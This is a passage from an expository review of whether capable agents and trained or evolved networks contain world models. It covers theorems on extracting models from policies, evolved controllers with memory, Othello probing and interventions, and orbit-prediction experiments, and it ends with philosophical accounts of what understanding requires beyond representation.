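The result depends on goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only goals that its next action will settle, even a perfect policy can't be used to bound any transition probability. Suppose one push opens the door with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6. An agent that wants the door open right now picks the first, but it would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, because it needs to know only which action is better. The result is therefore compatible with Brooks's robots, which reacted from moment to moment. Similarly, if a search over programs scores only immediate results, a program it finds can get a perfect score even if its policy doesn't determine a model of this kind.

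*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of the assumptions. The first extension allows the agent to act at random, but requires δ to be below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin between red and green for every k, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Below that limit, the observer finds the value of k at which red becomes the more frequent choice. The guarantee is weaker than before. For the same door, with 50 tries and δ = 0.1, the possible error rises from about 0.075 to about 0.12.

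The second extension is to agents that can't fully see what state they are in. The theorem holds even for an agent that sees nothing. A blind robot can wander at random, and in this kind of environment it will eventually return to the door and push it. The robot needs knowledge only to choose which button to press at the start, and for that it must still know roughly how likely the door is to open.

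Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. The goals concern the true state of the environment, so the blind robot could achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent whose observations never changed could do perfectly without knowing anything about its environment. Cifuentes also thinks the theorem might fail if the agent were penalized for taking longer, since wandering at random would then no longer be the best strategy.

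The third extension needs only much simpler goals, each with two alternatives. The observer asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a perfect agent prefers seven failures in a row to one success, but one success to eight failures, then P must lie between about 0.19 and 0.20. The number of these questions grows only in proportion to the depth, and the error shrinks faster than in the original theorem, roughly as (log n)/n.

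Most real agents do well at some goals and badly at others, so a bound on every goal is hard to satisfy. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) uses average performance instead, and proves that agents that do well enough on average under uncertainty must have world models and a memory that works like a set of beliefs. Nayebi points out that the classical results had shown only that an agent could use them to act optimally, not that it needed them.

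### Extracting a model and using one

Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider can calculate a world model from a general agent's policy. They say that such agents "contain" world models, but they also state that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model, for planning or anything else, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

In the door example, the robot's choices for k from 0 to 50 make a list of 51 answers: 25 greens followed by 26 reds. A program could store this list and look up the answer for each k. An observer who found the switch at 25 would correctly infer that the door opens half the time. But the program has no state that stands for this probability, and it could not use the list to work out the chance of three openings in a row. In the terms of the previous section, the list satisfies the condition of information, but the probability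 the observer infers from it does not satisfy the condition of use.

Information about the environment's dynamics has to be somewhere inside a very capable agent, because the agent's internal workings produce its policy. Richens and colleagues make this point about neural networks, and it gives researchers good reason to expect that they can find the information in such a network. But the stored list also contains this information, so to show that a network has an internal model, researchers would have to find states that it uses to work things out.

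The method can also miss a model that an agent has. An agent might have an accurate model but plan so badly with it that it fails at most goals, and its policy would then poorly reflect what it has learned. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this too, and note that examining the agent's internals might work in such cases.

How much an outsider can learn about an environment from an agent's policy depends heavily on the range of goals the agent pursues. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent that pursues a single fixed reward. They assume that, before observing the agent, the observer considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. If the environment has n states and m actions, an optimal policy conveys exactly n log₂ m bits about it, the most that any rule assigning one of m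 actions to each of n states could convey. For an environment the size of the one in Richens and colleagues' experiment, this is about 46 bits. That environment has 100 combinations of state and action, each with its own probabilities for what happens next, so the policy conveys less than half a bit per combination. Perfect success at one task therefore reveals very little about the environment's dynamics.

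### From behaviour to inner structure

A large enough lookup table could match the behaviour of any agent over a limited time, so no theorem based only on behaviour can establish what is inside the system. *Agent-Structure Problem* (2026), a topic page on the forum LessWrong, describes the open question as whether systems that behave like agents must also have the internal structure of agents. It lists a 2019 post by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant as the earliest discussion. One hope is that limits on memory will rule out the table and other ways of succeeding without a model.

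Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem uses such a limit. Suppose a system watches 100 flips of a coin that may be biased. Later, someone offers it a bet on the next flip, at odds it couldn't have known in advance. The system could store the whole sequence of flips, which would take 100 bits. But the order of the flips gives no information about the bias, so the system only needs the number of heads, which has 101 possible values and fits in seven bits. It can't store less information than that number. After 61 heads the next flip is a little more likely to be heads than after 60, so there are some odds at which the system should bet on heads in the first case and not in the second. If its memory didn't distinguish the two cases, it would sometimes make the wrong decision.

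Wentworth's general result has four conditions. The decision-maker makes the best possible decisions. It receives information in at least two stages, so it has to keep something from the first. Keeping information uses resources, so it keeps as little as it can. Later information can pose enough different problems that any difference in what it should believe will affect some decision. Under these conditions, the contents of its memory correspond one to one with the probabilities that the early information implies for the state of the system it is dealing with. Unlike Harwood's theorem, this result describes something inside the decision-maker. The memory also meets some of the stricter conditions for representation, because it stands in for evidence that is no longer there and later decisions depend on it.

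But a one-to-one correspondence does not require structure in the memory. The system could store the code 17 for 60 heads and the code 92 for 61, with no relation among the codes that mirrors the relation among the numbers. It would then need a long list specifying what to do for each combination of code and odds. Wentworth's conditions allow such a list because they limit only the information the system carries from the first stage to the second, not the size of the program that acts on it. The proof also assumes perfect decisions and the smallest possible memory, and programs found by search rarely have either.

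Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, says a full solution would show that any system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of states very probably has a world model and a separate process that searches for plans. The world model would take in observations and answer queries, and the planning process would take in a goal and return a plan. Wentworth gives no credit for proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, and explicitly excludes the good regulator theorem for this reason.

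A reader of Wentworth's post replied with a design for an agent that has no separate parts for modelling and planning. It starts with a rough plan and generates a batch of possible world models at random. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence and adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, giving more weight to those that fit better, then repeats the process with a new batch. In the long run it should arrive at the same plan as an agent with a proper model, but its overall picture of the world would not be stored in its memory. The agent does still use world models briefly, so the example is better evidence against the need for a separate model than against the need for models in general. The reader thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient agents must keep modelling and planning separate.

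The discussion that followed included a case close to a search over programs, in which a computer sends out robots that follow simple fixed rules, with no models or plans of their own. Each day it picks the robots that collected the most of some resource and builds more like them. Over time the robots get better at collecting it, but if there is a world model anywhere, it is spread across the computer, the robots and their surroundings. To speed this up, the engineers could have the computer use video from the robots to train a predictor that estimates how well a new set of rules would do, then search for rules that the predictor rates highly. The predictor is an obvious world model, but it belongs to the search, and the robots that the search produces might still have none.

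## What evolved and trained systems have been found to represent

To find out whether robots like these have models of their own, someone would have to examine the rules that control them. Researchers have looked for models inside programs found by search since the 1990s, first in evolved programs and later in trained neural networks.

### Evolved programs with memory

A program found by basic genetic programming typically computes an output from its current inputs and stores nothing for later. In 1994, Astro Teller's *The Evolution of Mental Models* gave such programs 20 memory cells that they could read and write. The programs had to push boxes around a 6-by-6 grid. A program without memory makes the same move whenever its inputs are the same, so if a move has no effect, it may repeat that move forever. A program can avoid this by sometimes choosing moves at random or by remembering what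 has happened. In Teller's runs, programs that made intelligent use of memory quickly and permanently displaced both the purely reactive programs and those that relied on chance.

A program can use memory without having a model of the world. For example, it might use one cell to count its moves and turn after every third one. *The Evolution of Agents that Build Mental Models and Create Simple Plans* (Andre, 1995) extended the approach to planning. Researchers also needed a way to compare evolved programs by measuring how much information about the world each one holds in its internal states.

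Marstaller and colleagues designed their measure R for this. It is the uncertainty about the world that remains after reading the sensors, minus the uncertainty that remains after reading the internal states as well:

R = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

E is the state of the environment, S the sensor reading and M the internal states. Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right, and it has passed out of view. The sensors read the same either way, so they leave one bit of uncertainty about its direction. If an internal node recorded the direction while the block was visible, reading the node removes that bit, and R = 1 − 0 = 1. If the sensors do show the direction and the node just copies them, the sensors already leave no uncertainty, so R = 0 − 0 = 0, as it would for the camera's chip.

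Marstaller and colleagues then evolved agents for a task that involves this kind of memory. The agent sits at the bottom of a 20-by-20 grid of squares. Blocks fall one at a time, moving one square down and one sideways at each step. The agent should catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. It has four upward-looking sensors, two on each side of a blind gap two squares wide.

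A block that covers both left-hand sensors could be small, or it could be large with its other half over the gap. If the agent stays where it is and only the inner left-hand sensor is on at the next step, the block must be small. But an agent that has forgotten the earlier reading can't tell whether the block came from the left or has just emerged from the gap, so it doesn't know where the block will land.

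The researchers ran an evolutionary search 200 times each for neural networks and for Markov brains, which had the same number of nodes but connected them with logic gates. Each run lasted 10,000 generations, with 100 candidates per generation. A controller's score was the share of correct outcomes across all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction. Eighteen of the 200 Markov brain runs produced a controller that got all 80 right, while the best neural network got 77.

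Average R rose over the generations in both kinds of controller, and rose more in those with logic gates. At the end of the runs, logic-gate controllers with higher scores also tended to have higher R (a correlation of 0.55). Among the neural networks there was no clear relationship (−0.10, which could easily be chance). Marstaller and colleagues suggest that the neural networks found it harder to form memories, but the way R was measured may also be partly responsible. To calculate it, they rounded the activity of each internal node in the neural networks to one of two values. Rounding can only discard information about the world, so the networks may have stored more than R detected, though Marstaller and colleagues argue that it does not bias the result. If, as they also say, the task can't be done without memory, then a network that got 77 out of 80 right presumably had some.

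Other measurements support the idea that the logic-gate controllers relied on what they stored. As these controllers evolved, their movements depended less on the latest sensor reading. Their internal states also carried more information about the world two steps earlier than about the present, which makes sense because an agent needs at least two readings to tell which way a block is moving. In the researchers' view, the controllers evolved a capacity to represent, and the representations themselves form afresh as each block falls.

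It was much harder to explain how any of this worked. Marstaller and colleagues reduced one perfect controller to eight lines of logic and still called its design "epistemically opaque", meaning that nobody understands it at a basic level. Most features were spread over several nodes. Two nodes can also jointly represent a feature that neither represents alone. Suppose one node switches on and off at random, and a second matches it when the block is moving right and is in the opposite state when the block is moving left. The direction can be read exactly from the two nodes together, but not at all from either one alone.

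A controller could score well on R by storing facts it never uses. The researchers partly addressed this by forcing individual nodes permanently on or off and discarding those that made no difference to the score. This shows that the remaining nodes affect the score, but not that they do so because of what they record about the block. A stricter test would reverse the stored direction while the block is falling and check whether the agent goes to the wrong place. *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Kirkpatrick, 2021) addresses the related problem of how to encourage evolution to produce such representations.

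A small change to the task can remove the need for memory. In experiments that Randall Beer published in 1996 and 2003, evolved agents had to tell circles from diamonds, but the objects fell straight down. The agent could move sideways to get different views of the object. Marstaller and colleagues explain that once the agent's network settles into one of two stable patterns of activity, that pattern can directly make the agent stay or move away. The agent doesn't have to remember where the object was or work out where it will land.

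Marstaller and colleagues describe the stable pattern as representing a category, in this case "circle". But it may only link looking to moving, and the agent can't use it to work out anything else about the object. So evolution can produce an agent that sorts objects into categories without any evident model of them. Whether it produces more than that may depend on something as minor as the angle at which the objects fall.

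### Reading and editing a network's internal board

Trained networks usually have too many nodes for anyone to write out their logic, so researchers use probes and interventions instead. A probe is a small decoder trained to read a feature of the domain from a network's internal states. In an intervention, researchers change those states and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

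The best-known example concerns the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing the colour of every disc, including those that have changed several times.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello games, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The model learned to continue games with legal moves, including games it had not seen in training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to an unseen listener who hears you play and calls out legal moves. You then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches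 your board. The seeds show that the listener has a record of the game, but to find out whether the listener uses it, you would have to move a seed and see what the listener calls next.

To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activations. The probes succeeded, but that doesn't by itself show that the network represented the board. The list of moves determines the position, so a powerful enough probe could work it out from a network that had stored only the moves. The successful probes were small neural networks, and simpler linear probes did badly.

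A linear probe can do very little computation of its own, so if one succeeds, the network must have already done most of the computation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) describes a probe that takes 512 numbers from inside an Othello network and computes three scores for each square, one for each possible state. Each score is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, and the probe picks the state with the highest score.

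Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because the Othello network records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe with fixed weights cannot translate it into colours. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" could read the board. They tested these probes on 1,000 games held back from training and compared them with probes on an untrained network. Hazineh and colleagues found that a linear probe works even on an Othello network with a single layer.

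Interventions test whether the network uses this board. Li and colleagues altered the network's activity to match a different position, and could then steer the network towards moves that suited that position. Nanda and colleagues found a simpler way to do this. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains how it works for an empty square. The experimenter adds the direction that stands for "mine" to the network's activity, and the network then predicts moves as if the current player had a disc there.

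This is strong evidence of an internal representation. The altered board doesn't match the real game, and the network's predictions go wrong as they would if it were relying on that board. The chess program's array has the same kind of mismatch after somebody moves a piece without updating it, although no programmer designed the network's board.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues that separate probes for each square can't measure how well the squares fit together into a meaningful whole, and that some earlier results may have been side effects of probing. The paper uses a different method to test a wider range of language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concludes that the evidence for an internal board is now more direct.

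*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2024 analysis of how the network keeps its board up to date. The analysis found many local rules where a person would use one general rule. For example, if somebody has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as the other player's. That rule covers only one stretch of one row. This finding concerns how the network calculates the position, and it is compatible with the evidence that the network represents the position and uses it to predict moves.

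### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network might use its internal board to predict moves but not to learn anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They labelled Othello positions 0 or 1 at random, trained a network a little further on 100 labelled examples, and looked at its answers for other sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalises by position, it should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same position, and unrelated answers for sequences that lead to different positions.

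A transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An identical network with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not helped with either, even though the trained network's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time.

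The network was more likely to mistakenly treat two different positions alike if they allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong without changing the legal moves. It seems to have kept about as much of the board as its original task needed.

But another experiment in the same paper shows that learning to predict moves did give the transformer useful information about the board. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to identify, throughout a game, whether black or white had more discs. The transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one trained from scratch.

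In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to predict planets' orbits learns only what Johannes Kepler knew, or also something like Isaac Newton's law of force. In the 17th century, Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and he could predict their positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with the law F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. His law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with ellipses.

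They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where R² is the standard measure of fit, 1 is perfect, and the R is unrelated to Marstaller and colleagues' R). They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. It predicted the remaining forces poorly.

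In a larger version, the researchers trained the network on force values from thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search over programs in which the programs are formulas, to find a law that fitted the network's predictions. They ran it on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the strength of the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19m₁)). As a check, they gave a very simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

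The check shows that the search could have found Newton's law if the network's predictions had followed it. The strange formulas deserve less weight, because a search over formulas always returns something. They may mean only that no simple law fits the predictions, not that the network applies a strange law.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked them to predict the remaining force values. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had been trained on plenty of physics, so the result suggests that they failed to recognise when Newton's law applied. The test was small, though, and much stronger models have appeared since.

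Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the original network's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. Nothing indicated that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, so the network had to learn the order of the bins from examples. Liu and colleagues found by probing that it had learned this order only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. In the network's map of space, a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. The force depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a poor map.

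Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, adding some noise so that the networks would learn to cope with their own errors. Each network had to predict an elliptical orbit from a limited number of past positions, and this number largely determined what it represented:

| Past positions available | Fit of probe for force | Fit of probe for shape of ellipse |
|---|---|---|
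| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A little arithmetic helps to explain this. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that receives the last two positions already has what it needs for the first two terms, so all it has left to work out is the acceleration. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

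The networks with 100 positions also made more accurate predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Engineers who chose the network with the best score would therefore have kept the one that represents ellipses and discarded the one that represents force most precisely.

Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, for two reasons. First, all its planets orbit a sun of the same mass. When the sun's mass varies, as it did in the earlier experiment, two positions don't determine the force, because a planet could occupy the same two positions whether a light sun is curving its path slowly or a heavy sun is bending it sharply. Second, the new evidence comes from probes, which show that information about force is present but not that a network would use it on a new task. Still, the experiment makes it hard to deny that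 gradient training can produce a representation of force if the engineers supply the right inputs.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Researchers can check only a sample of what a network does with Othello or orbits. Kumar and colleagues studied networks small enough for researchers to see everything they compute. Each network takes the position of a point in a picture and returns a colour. Running it on every point draws the picture. Each node inside the network also produces one number for each point, so researchers can draw its activity as a picture too.

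Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and the visitor chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated the networks that generated the chosen pictures, combining them if there were several, to make the next 15. The networks started small and gained nodes over the generations. The search had no target, and visitors could continue from pictures that others had published. They found thousands of interesting pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

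Kumar and colleagues then used gradient training to produce a second network for each picture. They rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computed, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. (All three attempts to train the skull network with its original, sparser wiring failed.) The trained skull looked identical to the evolved one.

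The two skull networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and separate nodes correspond to the outline of the skull and to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most nodes show irregular patches that look nothing like a skull, and the left and right halves match only in the final output, after 12 layers.

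Suppose an early node computes a bell curve of the horizontal position x, such as exp(−x²), which gives about 0.78 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If later nodes receive information about horizontal position only through this node, everything they draw is symmetrical, and changing any later weight changes both sides together. Another network could draw the same picture using one group of nodes for the left side and another for the right. The two sides would match only because the groups happened to have matching weights, and changing one weight would usually break the symmetry.

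Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation a *unified factored representation*, in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the second kind a *fractured entangled representation*, in which the network handles one regularity in several disconnected places and mixes features that should be independent. They compare the second kind to badly written software, full of copied code and special cases.

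Researchers compared the evolved and trained networks by changing one weight at a time. In the evolved network that drew a skull, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the one that drew an apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained skull network distorted the image in ways that made no visual sense. The researchers chose the paper's examples to show both kinds of network at their best, and they also published the complete set.

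Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was just as orderly but had each feature spread across many nodes, which looking at single nodes would miss. They used a standard statistical method to find the main patterns in a layer's activity, and they also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull image still lost its structure, while the evolved network's kept changing in meaningful ways. Networks they trained with a more conventional design showed the same disorder.

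They attribute the difference to the order of discovery. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a face, so the later features were built on it. Gradient training optimized directly for the finished skull, and nothing in that process favored establishing symmetry first. Evolution alone probably doesn't explain the difference. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, and it produced networks with many more nodes and connections than the originals. If the lack of a target explains the difference, most searches over programs have the same problem as gradient training, because they score every candidate against a fixed task.

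The comparison favours the evolved networks in one way, because their existing structure shaped the pictures they produced, whereas the trained networks had to copy those pictures exactly. The paper also examines only three pictures in depth, and people had chosen all three because they liked them.

A follow-up that shares two of its authors with the original shows that gradient training can do better. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a network to draw the butterfly while a second network tried to compress the activity of each of its nodes. The second network received a node's activity at all 65,536 points of the picture, squeezed it through a layer of just two numbers, and tried to reconstruct the original. Simple, regular patterns survive this much better than messy ones. The researchers added the reconstruction error to the loss:

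total loss = error in the picture + λ × error in the reconstruction

The number λ sets how much regularity counts toward the score. The resulting network drew nearly the same butterfly as one trained in the ordinary way, but its nodes followed the butterfly's structure much more closely. The search may therefore not need visitors with no target in mind, as long as the score rewards orderly internal states as well as correct output.

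Judging such patterns by eye is subjective, so Sheppard and colleagues also tried a task with a clear measure of success, division with numbers that wrap around at 97. As in the addition task Furman described, success on new examples comes late in training, but the fastest version of the new method reached it in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. The saving in computation would be smaller because the second network also needs training.

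### What the output leaves out

The skull networks are a stronger case than the table and the loop for triangular numbers, which a new input can tell apart. Each skull network's picture shows its output at every point on the grid, so no further test on those points could distinguish the two networks. Anyone judging them by output would have to conclude that they represent the skull equally well.

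Kumar and colleagues argue that even when two networks produce the same outputs, their internal organisation affects what they can easily learn next, since learning consists of changes to a network's weights. It would be reasonable to ignore differences in internal organisation if nobody wanted the networks to do anything else. Vafa and colleagues' results give the argument some support. Across five kinds of network, those that generalised more according to Othello position also tended to learn new tasks about the board better, although the correlation varied from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task and the measure of success.

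It is less clear what these small cases imply about large language models. In each, researchers already knew the board, the law of gravity or the symmetry they were looking for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing requires knowing in advance what to look for, and nobody has a complete list of what a large model might represent.

Kumar and colleagues therefore look for signs of fracture in what large models do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got it wrong every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025, an image generator from OpenAI could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Such failures fit the idea that a model has separate procedures for what should be one skill. They could also have simpler causes, such as a shortage of pictures of apes' hands.

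A failure that disappears is just as hard to interpret. GPT-4 adds up animals correctly, but it may have learned either one general procedure for adding or enough separate ones to cover the cases people try. Studies of models' internal states give some evidence of separate procedures even when the answers are right. Kumar and colleagues cite one in which a version of Claude added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates of the two numbers.

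Large models may also have an advantage over the skull network because they are trained on many examples of most regularities, which may push them towards representing each regularity once. The skull network was trained on a single skull, so little pushed it to treat symmetry as a general feature of skulls. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing whether more examples help by training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and eventually far more, and checking whether symmetry appears in its internal layers at some point.

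## What understanding requires beyond representation

The Othello network uses an internal board to predict moves, but whether it understands Othello depends partly on what people mean by understanding. Philosophers usually separate three kinds. A reader understands the sentence "the bridge collapsed" by knowing what it means. An investigator understands why the bridge collapsed by grasping the reason, perhaps that its bolts had rusted. An engineer understands bridges as a domain by grasping how loads, materials and shapes affect one another. An engineer who reads no English could understand bridges but not the sentence, and the investigator might know little about bridges beyond the rusty bolts.

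Most programs found by search never take sentences as input, so the question is whether they understand a domain, including why at least some things in it happen. For language models, the question is also whether they understand sentences, because they learn about most domains through text.

### A map, a textbook and a clockwork model

The usual argument that understanding takes more than representation points to objects that represent something but plainly understand nothing. A map represents towns and roads. An astronomy textbook represents the planets, and so does an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system whose gears move the planets at the right relative speeds.

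One reply is that none of them uses its own representations. That is clearly true of the map, which does nothing until someone reads it. It is also true of the textbook. But the textbook contains correct explanations of the planets' orbits and still doesn't understand them, so storing an explanation can't be enough for understanding either.

The orrery is a harder case because its parts act on one another. If gears with 7 and 83 teeth link the arms for the Earth and Jupiter, Jupiter goes round once for every 11.86 turns of the Earth, as the real planet does. The orrery can therefore move ahead to next year's positions without a reader, but it doesn't use those positions for anything. If a gear slips, its owner gets the wrong positions, but the orrery otherwise runs as before.

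A mechanical model of the solar system can easily be made to guide action. Suppose somebody runs a rod from the Earth ball to the Jupiter ball and links it to a telescope, so that the telescope keeps pointing at Jupiter even when clouds hide it. The device now uses its model to guide what it does, and a slipped gear would make it point at the wrong part of the sky. Yet hardly anyone would say that it understands the planets. The argument therefore still holds for this device, even though the reply defeats the usual examples.

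The argument doesn't show whether the telescope drive lacks some further ingredient or has too little of what it already has. Its model is very limited. Suppose the owner slides the Jupiter ball inwards until it is four times as far from the sun as the Earth is. A real planet there would take 8 years to go round, because the square of a planet's period in years equals the cube of its distance relative to the Earth's (8² = 4³). The ball would still take 11.86 years, because the gears record only each planet's period and nothing in the orrery records how that period depends on distance.

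### What might have to be added

Three cases help to compare philosophers' several proposals about what a device like this lacks. A rote learner can recite that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n+1)/2, and that this is because two copies of the triangle of dots fit together into a rectangle with n rows of n+1 dots, but can do nothing else with the formula or the explanation. A pocket calculator returns 5,050 for 100 × 101 ÷ 2. The Othello network is a program found by search that works, but nobody can ask it questions, because its only inputs and outputs are moves.

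Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, holds that understanding something means having a mental representation of it that one could alter in useful ways. Someone who can picture a triangle of 10 dots in four rows can add a dot to each row and see that there are now 14, while someone who has only learned by rote can't. Which representations count depends on their practical effects. Wilkenfeld intends the account to cover people and works of art as well as events.

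A useful but false representation is the hard case for Wilkenfeld. Ancient astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could adjust their system of circles and predict where the planets would appear. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, treats accuracy and usefulness as separate measures of how good an understanding is, so the astronomers' understanding of the planets was useful but inaccurate. *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* drops the requirement of accuracy. On that view, a network that predicts orbits by fitting ellipses understands them well enough for anyone who only wants predictions.

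Alison Hills (2016) argues in *Understanding Why* that understanding why something is so requires being able to follow another person's explanation of it, give one in your own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do all this in similar cases. This rules out someone who has only memorized an explanation. It also seems to rule out a mechanic who can tell from an engine's sound which part is failing but can't put the reasons into words. Hills could say that the mechanic has a skill without understanding why engines fail, but that seems harsh if the skill carries over to engines the mechanic has never heard.

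Finnur Dellsén (2020) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that to understand a domain is to grasp a model of what depends on what in it, and that understanding improves as the model becomes more accurate and comprehensive. The model also covers what does not depend on what. For example, learning that a pendulum's weight doesn't affect how long it takes to swing improves one's understanding of pendulums, although it is hardly an explanation. The mechanic can pass this test, but a weather-forecasting program seems to pass it too. Its equations relate pressure, temperature and wind in more detail than any forecaster could remember, and it can calculate what would happen if the sea were two degrees warmer. Anyone who denies that the program understands the weather has to say that it doesn't grasp its own model, and explain what grasping is.

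David Bourget (2017), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, argues that grasping is a matter of conscious experience. Someone who has never seen colours can believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping it, even if they draw the right conclusions from the belief. But a mathematician in dreamless sleep surely still understands calculus. Bourget could reply that she would grasp it if she woke up and thought about it, but then while asleep she has only the ability to have certain experiences. The sense of having grasped something can also mislead. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, cite a finding that people who are confident they understand a familiar mechanism discover how little they know when asked to explain it.

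| Understanding takes... | Rote learner | Calculator | Othello network |
|---|---|---|---|
| a representation one can usefully alter | No | No | To some extent |
| giving, following and applying explanations | No, only repeats one | No | No |
| a model of what depends on what | No | No | To some extent |
| a conscious grasp | Perhaps not | Presumably not | Presumably not |

The calculator fails even though it can get the right total for any n that fits on its display. It works on the numbers somebody types in and has no representation of the triangle, so it would also multiply 100 by 102 if somebody typed that by mistake.

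The accounts disagree about the Othello network. When experimenters altered its internal board, its predictions changed in a way that suggests it has a model of how legal moves depend on the position. It fails Hills's test partly because of its inputs and outputs. With a decoder that turned its internal board into sentences, it could report which discs make a move legal without knowing any more about Othello. It might still be unable to explain the rule in general, since it tracks the board with many local rules instead of one general one.

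If Bourget is right, nothing a program found by the search does can settle whether it understands, unless there is a reliable test for consciousness. On the other three accounts, researchers can test for understanding.

### Theories learned from a few examples

Cognitive scientists have asked for something close to Dellsén's models, but with the condition that a system learn them from very few examples. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that people learn causal theories this way and apply them to new tasks. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The best-known game-playing network of the time had trained for about 924 hours on each game, while the professional player it was compared with had practised for about two.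 A person who has learned the game can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest score or barely beating a friend, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

Their preferred alternative was also a search over programs. Lake and two colleagues had built a system that took a single example of an unfamiliar handwritten character and searched for a short program of pen strokes that could have drawn it. In tests of finding another example of the character among 20 characters from the same alphabet, the system was wrong 3.3% of the time and people 4.5%. The researchers had built in the idea that characters consist of strokes, and the system had learned from other alphabets how strokes usually go together.

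The gap in practice time has since narrowed a lot. In 2021, EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it, beat the human score on the median Atari game after two hours of play. But it still learned each game separately and for the game's own score, so it didn't meet the requirement of handling new goals.

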